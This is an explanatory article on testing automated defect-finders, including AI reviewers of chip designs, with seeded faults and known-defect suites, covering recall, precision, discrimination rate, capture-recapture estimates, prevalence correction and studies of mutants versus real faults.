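# Testing automated defect-finders with seeded faults and known-defect suites

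## What it means to test a defect-finder with known defects

An automated assessor is a tool or AI system that examines a program or chip design and reports defects in it. Static analyzers, for example, look for defects in source code without running it. Fuzzers run the software on large numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. Engineers have recently begun to use AI reviewers, which are language models that read a design together with its specification and give a verdict. All of these can miss defects, and most also raise alarms over correct code. The usual way to measure how often an assessor misses defects is to give it programs or designs with defects already on record and count how many of those defects it reports.

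Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a chip design written by an AI system is fit to manufacture. The auditor has a second AI system review the design, and it reports no defects. The auditor can't tell from this result whether the design has no defects or the reviewer missed them.

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an AI agent from their company, Verkor, that produced a small processor in 12 hours from a 219-word requirements document. Before the agent wrote the code, a subagent reviewed the plan for the processor's multiplier. It traced seven scenarios clock cycle by clock cycle, listed no critical issues and two major concerns, and recommended approval. Simulation later exposed a bug in the logic that should discard instructions fetched in error after a jump. The subagent's review did not cover that logic, so the bug does not count against the review.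 But nobody has a list of the multiplier's own defects, so nobody can say what share of them the review caught. Use in the field had not supplied a list either, because nobody had yet manufactured the processor, as Kundu pointed out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*.

AI-made designs are produced too quickly and are too large for an auditor to check in full by hand and compare the results with the defect-finder's. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presents a later version of the Verkor agent, which spent about 80 hours on an accelerator with 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units. Waiting for defects to show up in use is also impractical, because a chip's maker cannot patch it after manufacture, and the masks that print a chip in a leading process cost more than $30 million by the same paper's estimate. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which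 dominate chip design software, sell AI agents that write designs and others that verify them. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) tabulates claims made by these vendors or their customers about speed, coverage and cost, but none of the claims gives the share of defects that an agent catches.

A reviewer's *recall* is the share of existing defects that it reports, and an auditor cannot interpret an empty defect list without knowing it. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 designs, half of which have one defect each, and never raises a false alarm. If it reports 90 of the 100 defects, it passes 110 designs, of which 10, or 9%, are faulty. If it reports only 10, it passes 190 designs, of which 90, or 47%, are faulty. In the second case, approval is almost no evidence that a design is sound, because half of the designs were faulty to begin with.

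Recall is the share of the defects present that an assessor finds, so calculating it requires the total number of defects, including those the assessor missed. Ordinary designs do not come with that number. Researchers at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who have run a series of trials of static analyzers since 2008, explain in *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* that without a record of every weakness in a program, one cannot know which weaknesses the tools missed. Pooling reports from several assessors helps only in part, since the pool still lacks any defect that all of them missed.

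A known-defect test avoids this difficulty by starting with defects that are already known. The *ground truth* is the record of which defects a test design contains and where they are. Some may be *seeded faults*, which somebody put into the design on purpose, recording the location and kind of each. Others may be *native defects*, which arose in ordinary development, whether a person or an AI wrote the design. Seeding is an old practice in software engineering, where project leaders used it to check human testers. In *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, Cameron (2013) gives the basic calculation, which is the number of seeded faults the testers found divided by the number planted. He adds that the result describes the testing as a whole only if one assumes that the seeded faults are representative of the actual ones.

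### Hits, misses and false alarms

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports counts from a test close to the auditor's situation. It tests AI reviewers of chip designs at register-transfer level (RTL), the code-like description from which engineers build a digital chip. The test has 114 *matched pairs*. A matched pair is usually a faulty design and its corrected version, which the tester shows to the assessor separately. Here each pair is two modules for the same specification, one that passes a simulation test and one that fails it. In 97 pairs, the faulty module is a genuine failure of an AI code generator and the correct one is an independent reference solution, so the two can differ in more than the defect. In the other 17, engineers planted the fault by hand. The reviewer sees one module at a time and has to call it correct or buggy.

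Mahmud tested twelve AI models and published the results as percentages. The counts for three of those models are calculated from these percentages. The last column adds a hypothetical tool that reports every module as faulty.

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Tool that reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules reported | 110 | 112 | 84 | 114 |
| Faulty modules passed | 4 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
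| Correct modules reported | 2 | 67 | 47 | 114 |
| Correct modules passed | 112 | 47 | 67 | 0 |
| Pairs with both modules judged rightly | 108 | 46 | 41 | 0 |
| Recall | 96.5% | 98.2% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Precision | 98.2% | 62.6% | 64.1% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.8% | 58.8% | 41.2% | 100% |
| Discrimination rate | 94.7% | 40.4% | 36.0% | 0% |

*Recall* is the share of the defects present that the assessor reports. GPT-4.1 reported 112 out of 114. *Precision* is the share of the assessor's reports that are correct. GPT-4.1 reported 179 modules as defective, and 112 of those reports were correct. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct designs that the assessor reports as defective, which for GPT-4.1 was 67 out of 114. Tests of static analyzers often use a smaller unit than a module, called a *site*, which is a place in the program where an operation happens and a defect could therefore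 occur, such as a write to a block of memory.

Recall and precision are not enough to judge a tool on a suite that holds one correct module for every faulty one. A tool that reported every module would miss nothing, so its recall would be 100%, and half of its reports would be right, so its precision would be 50%. A tool that tossed a coin over each module would also be right in about half of its reports, because the 50% reflects the make-up of the suite, not the tool's skill. In ordinary code, where correct sites far outnumber faulty ones, the tool that reports everything would have a precision near zero.

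The Center for Assured Software at the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) introduced another score to deal with this, which NIST adopted. The *discrimination rate* is the share of defects that the tool reports in the faulty version and does not report in the corrected one. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, score each defect 1 or 0 and average over the suite, and they point out that a tool that flags every site scores 0%. A tool that decided by coin toss would score about 25%.

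GPT-4.1 looks slightly better than Claude Haiku 5.5 on recall alone, but its discrimination rate is less than half as high because it flagged both modules as defective in 66 of the 114 pairs. An engineer who relied on it would spend much of the day investigating sound code.

The same table also shows how far to trust an auditor's empty list. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B have nearly the same precision, so their defect reports are about equally trustworthy, but their approvals are not. GPT-4.1 passed 49 modules, of which 2 (4%) were faulty, while Llama 3.3 70B passed 97, of which 30 (31%) were faulty. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 116, of which 4 (3%) were faulty. An approval from GPT-4.1 is therefore about as reliable as one from Claude Haiku 5.5, but GPT-4.1 rejects more than half of the correct modules. Half of the modules in this suite are faulty, and a different mix would change these percentages.

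All of these scores depend on what the tester counts as a correct report. In the table, a reviewer gets credit for calling a faulty module buggy, whatever reason it gives. Mahmud also had the explanations checked against the actual defects. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but named the real defect in only 41%, so its recall would fall by almost half if it had to name the defect to get credit.

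A related problem in trials of static analyzers is that two tools can describe the same defect in different words or at different lines. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of kinds of software weakness, has overlapping entries, so a tool can correctly report the same memory error under a narrow entry or the broader one above it. NIST's organizers therefore match reports to defects by groups of entries. For the SATE VI trial, Delaitre and colleagues also recorded the chain of steps that leads to each defect, since a tool may place its warning at any of them.

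The ground truth can be wrong. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and then found six in which the "faulty" module had no logic error and failed its test only because of how the simulator handles timing and start-up. Across the twelve models, those six pairs had produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Until Mahmud removed them, most of the models seemed especially poor at finding faults in the output of one code generator.

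### Where the known defects come from

Testers have drawn known defects from four main sources: small artificial programs, faults injected into real programs, recorded historical defects, and errors made by AI generators. A standard for the suite itself helps in comparing these sources. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015) set out three requirements that NIST has used since. The first is *relevance*: the test cases should resemble the code on which people will use the tool, in complexity and in history. The second is *ground truth*. The third is *statistical significance*, which requires many comparable defects of each kind. If a suite contains only one example of some defect, a tool that happens to miss it ranks badly even if it nearly always finds defects of that kind.

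On this view, a perfect suite would consist of large production programs in which somebody had identified every defect. The 2015 paper states that no such suite exists and that making one would consume immense resources. Suites that meet two of the requirements are easy to find. Ordinary production software, for example, is relevant by definition and offers statistical significance if it is large enough, but it has no ground truth. Experts can judge each of a tool's warnings on it and so compute precision, but they can't compute recall because they don't know how many defects the tool missed.

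Artificial programs have ground truth and statistical significance, because a generator can combine templates into tens of thousands of small programs, each with one defect at a known line. Merced's *Source Code Analysis Tool Evaluation* describes how the NSA found it hard to identify the errors that tools had missed in real source code. The NSA then adopted test cases that each contain a coding flaw and one or more safe ways of doing the same thing, which gives the matched pairs. These programs lack relevance, however, because they are much smaller and simpler than working software.

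Recorded historical defects come from bug trackers and public databases of reported vulnerabilities. They are relevant because they occurred in real programs, and they provide ground truth because their locations are known. The older version of the program and the later, repaired version form a matched pair. However, usable historical defects are few in number. When NIST's team searched the bug tracker of Wireshark, a widely used network analyzer, it found 49 vulnerabilities it could use, spread over several kinds. The ground truth is also partial, because it covers only defects that somebody noticed and reported. A warning elsewhere in the program may be a false alarm, or it may point to an unrecorded defect, so historical defects are a poor basis for measuring precision.

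Fault injection aims to meet all three requirements at once. The tester uses a real program for relevance, plants many faults in it for statistical significance, and records the type and location of each as ground truth. In practice, injection provides statistical significance and ground truth, but relevance also depends on whether the faults are realistic. Delaitre and colleagues, who built most of the SATE VI suites this way, observed that the quality of injected bugs tends to decline as automation increases. They concluded that their injected bugs needed improvement because the tools did not find them at the same rate as existing bugs.

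NIST's scheme does not cover errors made by AI generators, but its criteria can be applied to them. These errors usually meet the criteria of relevance, at least for an auditor of AI-written designs, and ground truth, as long as a simulation or another check confirms each error. Statistical significance is harder to establish. Mahmud's suite has 97 generator failures, which are enough to tell a good reviewer from a bad one overall but too few to measure recall separately for each kind of defect. All 97 came from one model family, Qwen2.5-Coder, working on one set of design tasks. Their relevance is also limited because the modules are small, at 6 to 134 lines, while the accelerator in the Verkor paper has thousands of arithmetic units.

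The auditor with the empty list can get a recall figure for the reviewer from any of these sources within a few days. Whether that figure applies to the auditor's design depends partly on whether scores transfer to designs outside the suite. Those designs may be larger or written in another style, and an AI reviewer whose training data contained the test's answers loses that advantage on them. It also depends on whether seeded faults resemble the defects in AI-generated designs. Mahmud's reviewers missed small seeded faults less often than real generator errors in the same designs, so recall measured on seeded faults may overstate recall on the auditor's design.

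## What statistics allow one to infer from a score on seeded faults

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones a tester has missed. Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1970) had already recommended planting errors to train and motivate programmers, much as air defense crews put artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep the operators alert. Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a study for the U.S. Air Force, credits Mills with the estimation method and compares it to a wildlife census, in which biologists tag some fish, release them, and estimate the size of the population from the share of tagged fish in the next catch.

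Suppose a tester plants S seeded faults in a program that has an unknown number M of native defects. An assessor then finds s of the seeds and n of the native defects. If it finds both kinds at the same rate, n/M is about equal to s/S, so

M ≈ nS/s

If the assessor finds 80 of 100 seeded faults and 20 native defects, the estimated total number of native defects is 20 × 100/80 = 25, which leaves five still to be found.

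The probability model behind this is an urn. The seeds are red balls and the native defects white ones, and a blindfolded person draws s + n balls without putting any back. The chance that exactly s of them are red follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(s) = C(S, s) × C(M, n) / C(S + M, s + n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The value of M that makes the observed draw most probable is nS/s, rounded down to a whole number. In the example, the 95% interval from the same distribution runs from about 21 to 32 native defects, so between 1 and 12 remain.

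The estimate varies widely when the counts are small. The Polytechnic study considers a program with 80 native errors and 20 seeded ones, in which a tester finds 25 errors. If 5 of those are seeds, the formula gives exactly 80 native errors. If 6 are seeds it gives 63, and if 4 are it gives 105. The formula also gives slightly high estimates on average. The study recommends a corrected version that adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the resulting total, which removes almost all of this bias in programs with more than about 50 errors.

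The weak point is the assumption that every defect, seeded or native, is equally easy to find. According to the study, this "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland." Some errors are found at once and others are missed in every attempt, so an estimate based on the easy errors does not cover the hard ones.

Suppose the assessor in the example finds 80% of the seeds but only 25% of the native defects. The 20 native defects it found are then a quarter of the total, so there are 80, and 60 remain instead of 5. The tester sees the same counts whether 5 or 60 remain. The interval of 21 to 32 does not contain 80 because it accounts for sampling error but not for a difference between the two kinds of defect. Planting more seeds would only make the 80% figure more precise. Mahmud's AI reviewers also found a larger share of seeded defects than of native ones, and later sections give the size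 of this gap in other trials.

### Weighting by class of defect

One remedy is to sort the seeds into classes, measure recall separately for each class, and average the results, weighting each class by its share of the native defects.

A reviewer might find 90% of simple faults, such as a wrong operator on one line, and 10% of complex ones, such as two modules that disagree about timing. If 80% of the native defects in a design are simple, its recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. If only 20% are simple, its recall is 26%. A suite with equal numbers of each would give a recall of 50%, which is wrong for both designs.

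The tester can also match the seeds to the native errors in difficulty. In one of the Polytechnic examples, a program has 1,900 native errors, of which 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, and the tester plants 100 seeds in the same proportions. A debugger finds 40% of the easy errors, about 17% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which comes to 29 seeds and 551 native errors. Mills's formula gives 551 × 100/29 = 1,900. This estimate is correct despite the wide range of difficulty because the seeds are, on average, as hard to find as the native errors.

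Both methods require the tester to know the native mix, and the defects that an assessor finds are a poor guide to it. Suppose the reviewer above reports 45 simple and 5 complex native defects. A tenth of its finds are complex, but dividing each count by the recall for its class gives an estimate of 50 simple and 50 complex defects. This calculation does not require knowing the mix in advance, but it is fragile because one more or one fewer complex find changes the estimate for complex defects by 10. If the assessor finds nothing in a class, the calculation gives no estimate for that class, even if it contains many defects.

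Weighting also fails when the native defects in a class are harder to find than the seeds in that class. If the reviewer finds 10% of complex seeds but only 2% of complex native defects, its 5 finds correspond to 250 defects instead of 50. Using finer classes reduces the problem only if they group defects by what makes them hard for that reviewer to find.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) give an example from outside programming in *Catching One in Five*. They studied an AI judge that checks the conversations of an AI agent taking orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The judge did best on errors visible in a single reply and worst on those that appear only when one compares several turns. Detection also varied among the single-reply errors. The judge was better at catching replies in the wrong language than invented prices, because checking a price means comparing it with the contents of the cart.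 The test conversations contained more multi-turn errors than ordinary traffic would, so the researchers expect the judge to catch a larger share of errors in normal use.

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers have worked on the same weighting problem. They measure a *coverage factor*, the probability that a system correctly handles a fault, given that one has occurred. In the 1990s Jean Arlat, David Powell and colleagues at LAAS, a French research laboratory, developed the statistics for estimating it by injecting faults. Each of their trials combines a fault with an activity, which is what the machine is doing when the fault occurs. The activity matters because a corrupted memory cell, for instance, does no harm if the program never reads it. The coverage factor is the sum of the probabilities, in real operation, of all the combinations that the system handles correctly. Experimenters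 who inject faults in other proportions have to reweight their results by those probabilities to estimate coverage in real operation.

Recall on native defects has the same structure, with the surrounding design in place of the activity. A missing reset in a 50-line module and the same missing reset in a 5,000-line module are separate cases, because an assessor may find one and not the other. Seeds of the right kinds can therefore still give the wrong recall if they are in the wrong surroundings. Hardware engineers can often take the probabilities they need from records of component failures, but an auditor of AI-written designs has much less evidence for estimating them.

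### How many seeds a claim needs

A score from a small suite can also differ from the assessor's true recall by chance, even when the seeds are representative. Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact method for calculating confidence limits on a proportion such as recall in 1934. The lower 95% confidence limit is the recall at which an assessor would have a 2.5% chance of scoring at least this well, and the upper limit is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of scoring this badly or worse. If the assessor finds 80 of 100 seeds, the limits are 71% and 87%.

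The same method applies to Mahmud's suite of 114 faulty modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 reported 110 of them, which gives limits of 91% and 99%. GPT-4.1 reported 112, which gives 94% and almost 100%. The suite is too small to show which model has higher recall.

If an assessor's true recall is R and the seeds are independent, its chance of finding all N seeds is R to the power N. An assessor with 95% recall would find all of 58 seeds 5.1% of the time and all of 59 seeds 4.8% of the time. A tester who wants to claim a recall of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, therefore needs 59 seeds if the assessor misses none, and each miss increases the number needed.

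| Recall to support, at 95% confidence | Seeds needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers apply to each claim separately, so a tester would need at least 1,180 seeds to support 95% recall in each of 20 defect classes.

An assessor that finds none of N seeds has a recall of at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a batch of 100 conversations in which human review had confirmed 23 defects. The judge's pass-or-fail verdict, which the company used as its quality gate, had flagged none of them, so its recall on such defects is at most about 13%.

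Seeded faults can easily fail to be independent. A generator can plant the same fault in 59 files from one template, and an assessor that recognizes the template will find all 59, which is closer to one success than to 59. One way to allow for this is to resample in groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, calculates its intervals by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, since comments on the same paper tend to be similar. A tester of code can resample whole templates or whole programs in the same way, which gives wider intervals than treating each fault as independent.

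### What rarity does to precision

Recall and the false-alarm rate can stay the same from one body of code to another while precision collapses. If a share p of the sites is faulty, an assessor with recall R and false-alarm rate F has

precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

An assessor with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a precision of about 95% on a suite where half of the sites are faulty. If the same assessor examines 10,000 sites of which 1%, or 100, are faulty, it reports 90 of the faulty sites and 5% of the 9,900 correct ones, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 reports are right, a precision of about 15%.

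Medical screening has the same problem. *Screening Test Errors*, a help page for the statistical software StatsDirect, notes that the number of false positives often surprises people. In its hypothetical example, 2,000 patients with a disease and 2,000 without it take a test. The test is positive for 1,902 of the sick and 22 of the healthy, so 99% of the positive results are correct. If 1% of the patients had the disease, 47% of the positive results would be correct.

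StatsDirect mentions repeating the test as a remedy, for example running it three times and counting a patient as positive if at least two results are positive. If an assessor's errors were independent from run to run, this would cut a false-alarm rate of 5% to 0.7% and raise precision in the 10,000-site example to 58%. But a static analyzer normally gives the same output every time, and an AI reviewer that misreads a piece of code once is likely to misread it again.

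### Estimating how many designs are faulty

An auditor with thousands of AI-written modules may want to know what share of them is faulty, and not only which ones. The share that an assessor reports is a bad estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed defects. If the true share is p, the reported share is

q = Rp + F(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Suppose an assessor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate reports 180 of 2,000 modules, or 9%, as faulty. The corrected share is (9% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 4.7%, or about 94 modules, though the correction does not identify which ones.

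The correction adds uncertainty because R and F are themselves estimates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had found that the test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a false alarm for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is larger, at 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, which the earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people. A suite with thousands of faulty programs but only a few dozen correct ones would likewise leave the false-alarm rate, and therefore the corrected rate, uncertain.

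Poorly measured error rates can also produce impossible answers. If the reported share is below the estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number of faulty modules. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalog. For a catalog of films, the labeled sample contained only 3 items that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A weak assessor is also a problem because the correction divides by R − F, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the result becomes unstable when this difference is small. With a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, an error of one percentage point in the reported share changes the answer by 20 points.

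The correction uses only R and F from the known-defect suite, so the suite need not contain the same share of faulty designs as the auditor's collection. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimate, with several newer methods. They found that the newer methods became biased when the share of correct answers differed between the labeled cases and the test cases, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate did not. However, recall and the false-alarm rate must be the same in the suite and the collection, which is doubtful when the faults are seeded.

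Suppose 10% of the modules are faulty and the assessor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, a recall of 80% on seeds and a recall of 25% on native defects. It will report 3.4% of the modules as faulty. A correction that uses the recall on seeds gives an estimate of 3%, less than a third of the true share.

Checking a random sample by hand avoids the assumption and may require no more human work. Lee and colleagues compared the precision of two ways to use a fixed number of human labels, either to measure an AI judge's error rates and correct its verdicts or to label a random sample directly. They tested seven AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. None was accurate enough to beat direct labeling, though the best came close, and on an easier task a judge did beat it. An auditor whose engineers can inspect a few hundred randomly chosen modules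 should consider doing that first.

The correction fails when an assessor reports no defects. In the batch that Zhang and colleagues examined, the reported share was zero, so the formula gives zero or less whatever the true share is. The judge had described many defects in its notes, but the company's software did not use those notes. The software failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so the reported share of zero gave no information about other defects.

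An auditor who has measured a reviewer's recall can use an empty list to limit how many defects the design might have. If a design has k defects and the reviewer finds each one independently with probability R, the chance of an empty list is (1 − R) to the power k. At 90% recall, the reviewer would miss a single defect 10% of the time and both of two defects 1% of the time. At 95% confidence, an empty list therefore rules out two or more defects, but not one. At 20% recall, it rules out only 14 or more. These limits are too low if the defects have a common cause, since a reviewer that misses one of them will probably miss the others.

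### Two senses of calibration

Writers on testing use *calibration* in two senses. The first is measuring an assessor's error rates, as when Cameron writes that seeded faults "calibrate" a testing process, or when Lee and colleagues call their human-labeled cases a calibration dataset. The second applies to an assessor that states a confidence with each verdict. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct. A tester checks this by grouping the verdicts by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts.

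Measuring a tool's recall does not show whether its stated confidence is accurate, and a tool with accurate confidence can still have low recall. A static analyzer that states no confidence can have a well-measured recall of 20%. An AI reviewer might make 10 reports at 90% confidence, be right in 9, and miss the program's other 91 defects. Its confidence would be accurate across the 10 reports, but its recall would be 9%.

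Error rates for a whole collection also don't show which individual verdicts to trust. The catalog judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly canceled, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points even though 24 individual verdicts were wrong.

Confidence is also more sensitive than error rates to how common defects are. On a suite where half of the sites are faulty, the assessor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate is right in 95% of its reports, so a stated confidence of 95% would be well calibrated. On code where 1% of the sites are faulty, its recall and false-alarm rate may be the same, but only 15% of its reports are right, so a stated confidence of 95% would be far too high. The tester can correct for this if the share of faulty sites is known. On the suite, the odds that a report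 is right are 18 to 1. In the code, correct sites outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so the tester divides those odds by 99 and gets 2 to 11, or about 15%.

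## Experiments comparing small artificial faults with real ones

The easiest way to get thousands of seeded faults is to have a program make them. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with one small change, such as a swapped operator. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed in 1978 that programmers use mutants to judge their tests, and researchers have since run several studies to check whether mutants behave like real faults. In most of these studies they scored test suites, which are collections of tests that run a program and check its output, so the results don't carry over directly to an AI reviewer that reads code.

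### How mutation testing works

The tester starts with a program that passes all its tests. A tool creates a mutant, a copy of the program with one operator, constant or statement changed, and runs the tests on it. If a test fails, the suite has detected the mutant. The tool repeats this with a different change each time. The suite's *mutation score* is the share of mutants it detects, which is its recall when the mutants are counted as the defects.

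*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```java
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b)
        return a;
    return b;
}
```

The notes give three mutants of this function. The table shows what each version returns for two possible tests.

| Version | min(1, 2) | min(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| `<` changed to `>` | 2 | 2 |
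| `if` statement deleted | 2 | 1 |
| `<` changed to `<=` | 1 | 1 |

A suite that contains only min(1, 2) detects the first two mutants, and a suite that contains only min(2, 1) detects just the first. No test can detect the last one, because changing `<` to `<=` only affects which number the function returns when the two are equal. A mutant that differs from the original in its text but not in its behavior is called an *equivalent mutant*.

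Equivalent mutants are not faults, so an assessor is right not to report them, but a careless tester will record a miss. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier estimates that 10% to 23% of all mutants are equivalent. If 15% of the mutants in a suite were equivalent and counted as misses, a perfect assessor would score 85%.

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so testers use approximations. One is to run a very large pool of tests and discard every mutant that none of them detects, though this also discards mutants that do change the program's behavior but that the pool is too weak to detect. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, instead ask a language model to write a test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.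 They keep the mutant only if the model succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. This guarantees that the mutant changes behavior, but it also selects faults that a language model can understand, which could inflate the score of an AI reviewer tested on them.

### Two hypotheses about programmers and faults

The 1978 proposal rests on two assumptions. The first, the *competent programmer hypothesis*, is that programmers write code that is correct or nearly so. If so, most real faults are small departures from a correct program. The second, the *coupling effect*, is that tests that detect all simple faults will also detect most complex ones. If both are true, a tester can measure how well a test suite detects real faults by planting only simple ones.

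Experiments on these assumptions have measured three things. *Equal difficulty* means that tests detect mutants and real faults at the same average rate. *Coupling* means that a test that exposes a particular real fault also detects some mutant. *Correlation* means that test suites with higher mutation scores also detect more real faults.

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose three assessors find 90%, 80% and 70% of the mutants in a program and 30%, 20% and 10% of its real faults. The correlation is perfect, but each mutation score overestimates recall on real faults by 60 percentage points. If the assessors instead found 70%, 80% and 90% of the real faults, in that order, mutants and real faults would be equally hard to find on average, but the ranking of the assessors would be reversed.

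### Equal difficulty

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared detection rates on eight C programs. One, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 5,905 lines and 38 real faults, which its developers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven had 137 to 513 lines each, with faults that engineers had planted by hand and tried to make realistic. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a large pool.

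The average suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults in Space. In the seven small programs, it detected 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are about as hard to detect as real faults, and that hand-planted faults are harder to detect than either. The comparison with real faults depends on a single program. The hand-planted faults were harder because, as Andrews and colleagues point out, the people who built the small programs had discarded about 38% of the proposed faults that too many tests detected. A tester can therefore make seeded faults about as hard to detect as desired by choosing which ones to keep.

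*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) reports a different result for Java programs. The researchers studied eight methods for ordering tests to expose faults early, and measured how quickly each ordering exposed 357 real faults and more than 35,000 mutants. The methods looked about 20% better on mutants than on real faults. When the researchers removed mutants that are trivial to detect, and mutants that any test detecting some other mutant would also detect, the methods looked about 3% worse on the remaining mutants than on real faults.

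Existing tests detected 245,767 of the mutants in the five programs, but the same filter removed all but 21,738 of these as redundant. A confidence interval that treated all 245,767 as independent seeds would be far too narrow.

### Coupling

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran the largest of the early studies of coupling, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They went through 1,179 bug fixes in five Java programs and kept the 357 faults they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that were identical except that one included a test that exposed the fault. They counted a fault as coupled if adding this test also made the suite detect at least one more mutant.

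By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants. For the other 95, the exposing test detected no additional mutant. Just and colleagues examined these by hand and judged that stronger versions of existing mutation operators (the rules a tool follows to make its changes) would produce mutants coupled to 25 of them, including missing `return` statements, swapped arguments and calls to a similar but wrong library method. New operators would do the same for another 7, such as a missing call to clean up a piece of text. They found no suitable operator for the remaining 63, nearly half of which came from one mathematics library.

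Part of the 73% comes from tests reaching new code. When the exposing test ran statements that no earlier test had run, the mutation score rose in 94% of cases. When it ran no new statements, the score rose in 59%, and the test detected only 2 additional mutants on average.

Mutation operators fitted to a particular project can produce mutants coupled to more faults. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016), in *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, replaced variable names, function names and constants with others from the same program. Adding these mutants to the usual ones raised the share of coupled faults among the 253 studied to 80%, but the new operators produced about four times as many mutants as the standard set.

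### Correlation

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found a statistically significant correlation between a suite's mutation score and its detection of real faults. Detection correlated less strongly with the share of statements that a suite runs.

Test-suite size complicates this finding. A suite of 1,000 tests will usually detect more mutants and more real faults than a suite of 10, so mutation score and real-fault detection will correlate across suites of different sizes even if the score has no predictive value beyond size. When Mike Papadakis and colleagues controlled for size in a 2018 study of real faults in large C and Java programs, all the correlations were weak. Mutants were still useful for choosing tests, since the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

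This is compatible with the 73% figure. Just and colleagues used about 230,000 mutants for 357 faults, or roughly 640 per fault. If a test that exposes a fault detects 2 more of those 640 mutants, the mutation score rises by only 0.3 percentage points, which other differences between suites can easily obscure. A suite can also detect 95% of the mutants and still miss the two that the fault-exposing test would detect.

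For someone choosing between assessors, their ranking matters more than their scores. Luo and colleagues' results on ranking are discouraging. The method that did best on mutants was not always the best on real faults, and agreement between the two rankings varied from program to program.

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski measured coupling and resemblance separately, comparing 86 real faults in training data and training programs with two kinds of mutants. Pre-training mutants come from changing the data or the training program and then training the neural network. Post-training mutants come from altering a trained network, for example by shuffling some of its weights.

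Training is partly random, so the researchers trained each version five times. For each test input t they calculated a detection probability, the share of runs in which the original network classified t correctly and the altered one did not. Writing m(t) for this probability on the mutant and f(t) for the real fault, they defined

coupling strength = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)

similarity = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t))

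Suppose a mutant always fails on 10 inputs, and the real fault always fails on those 10 and on 90 others. The coupling strength is 10/10 = 1, because every input that exposes the mutant also exposes the fault. The similarity is only 10/100 = 0.1.

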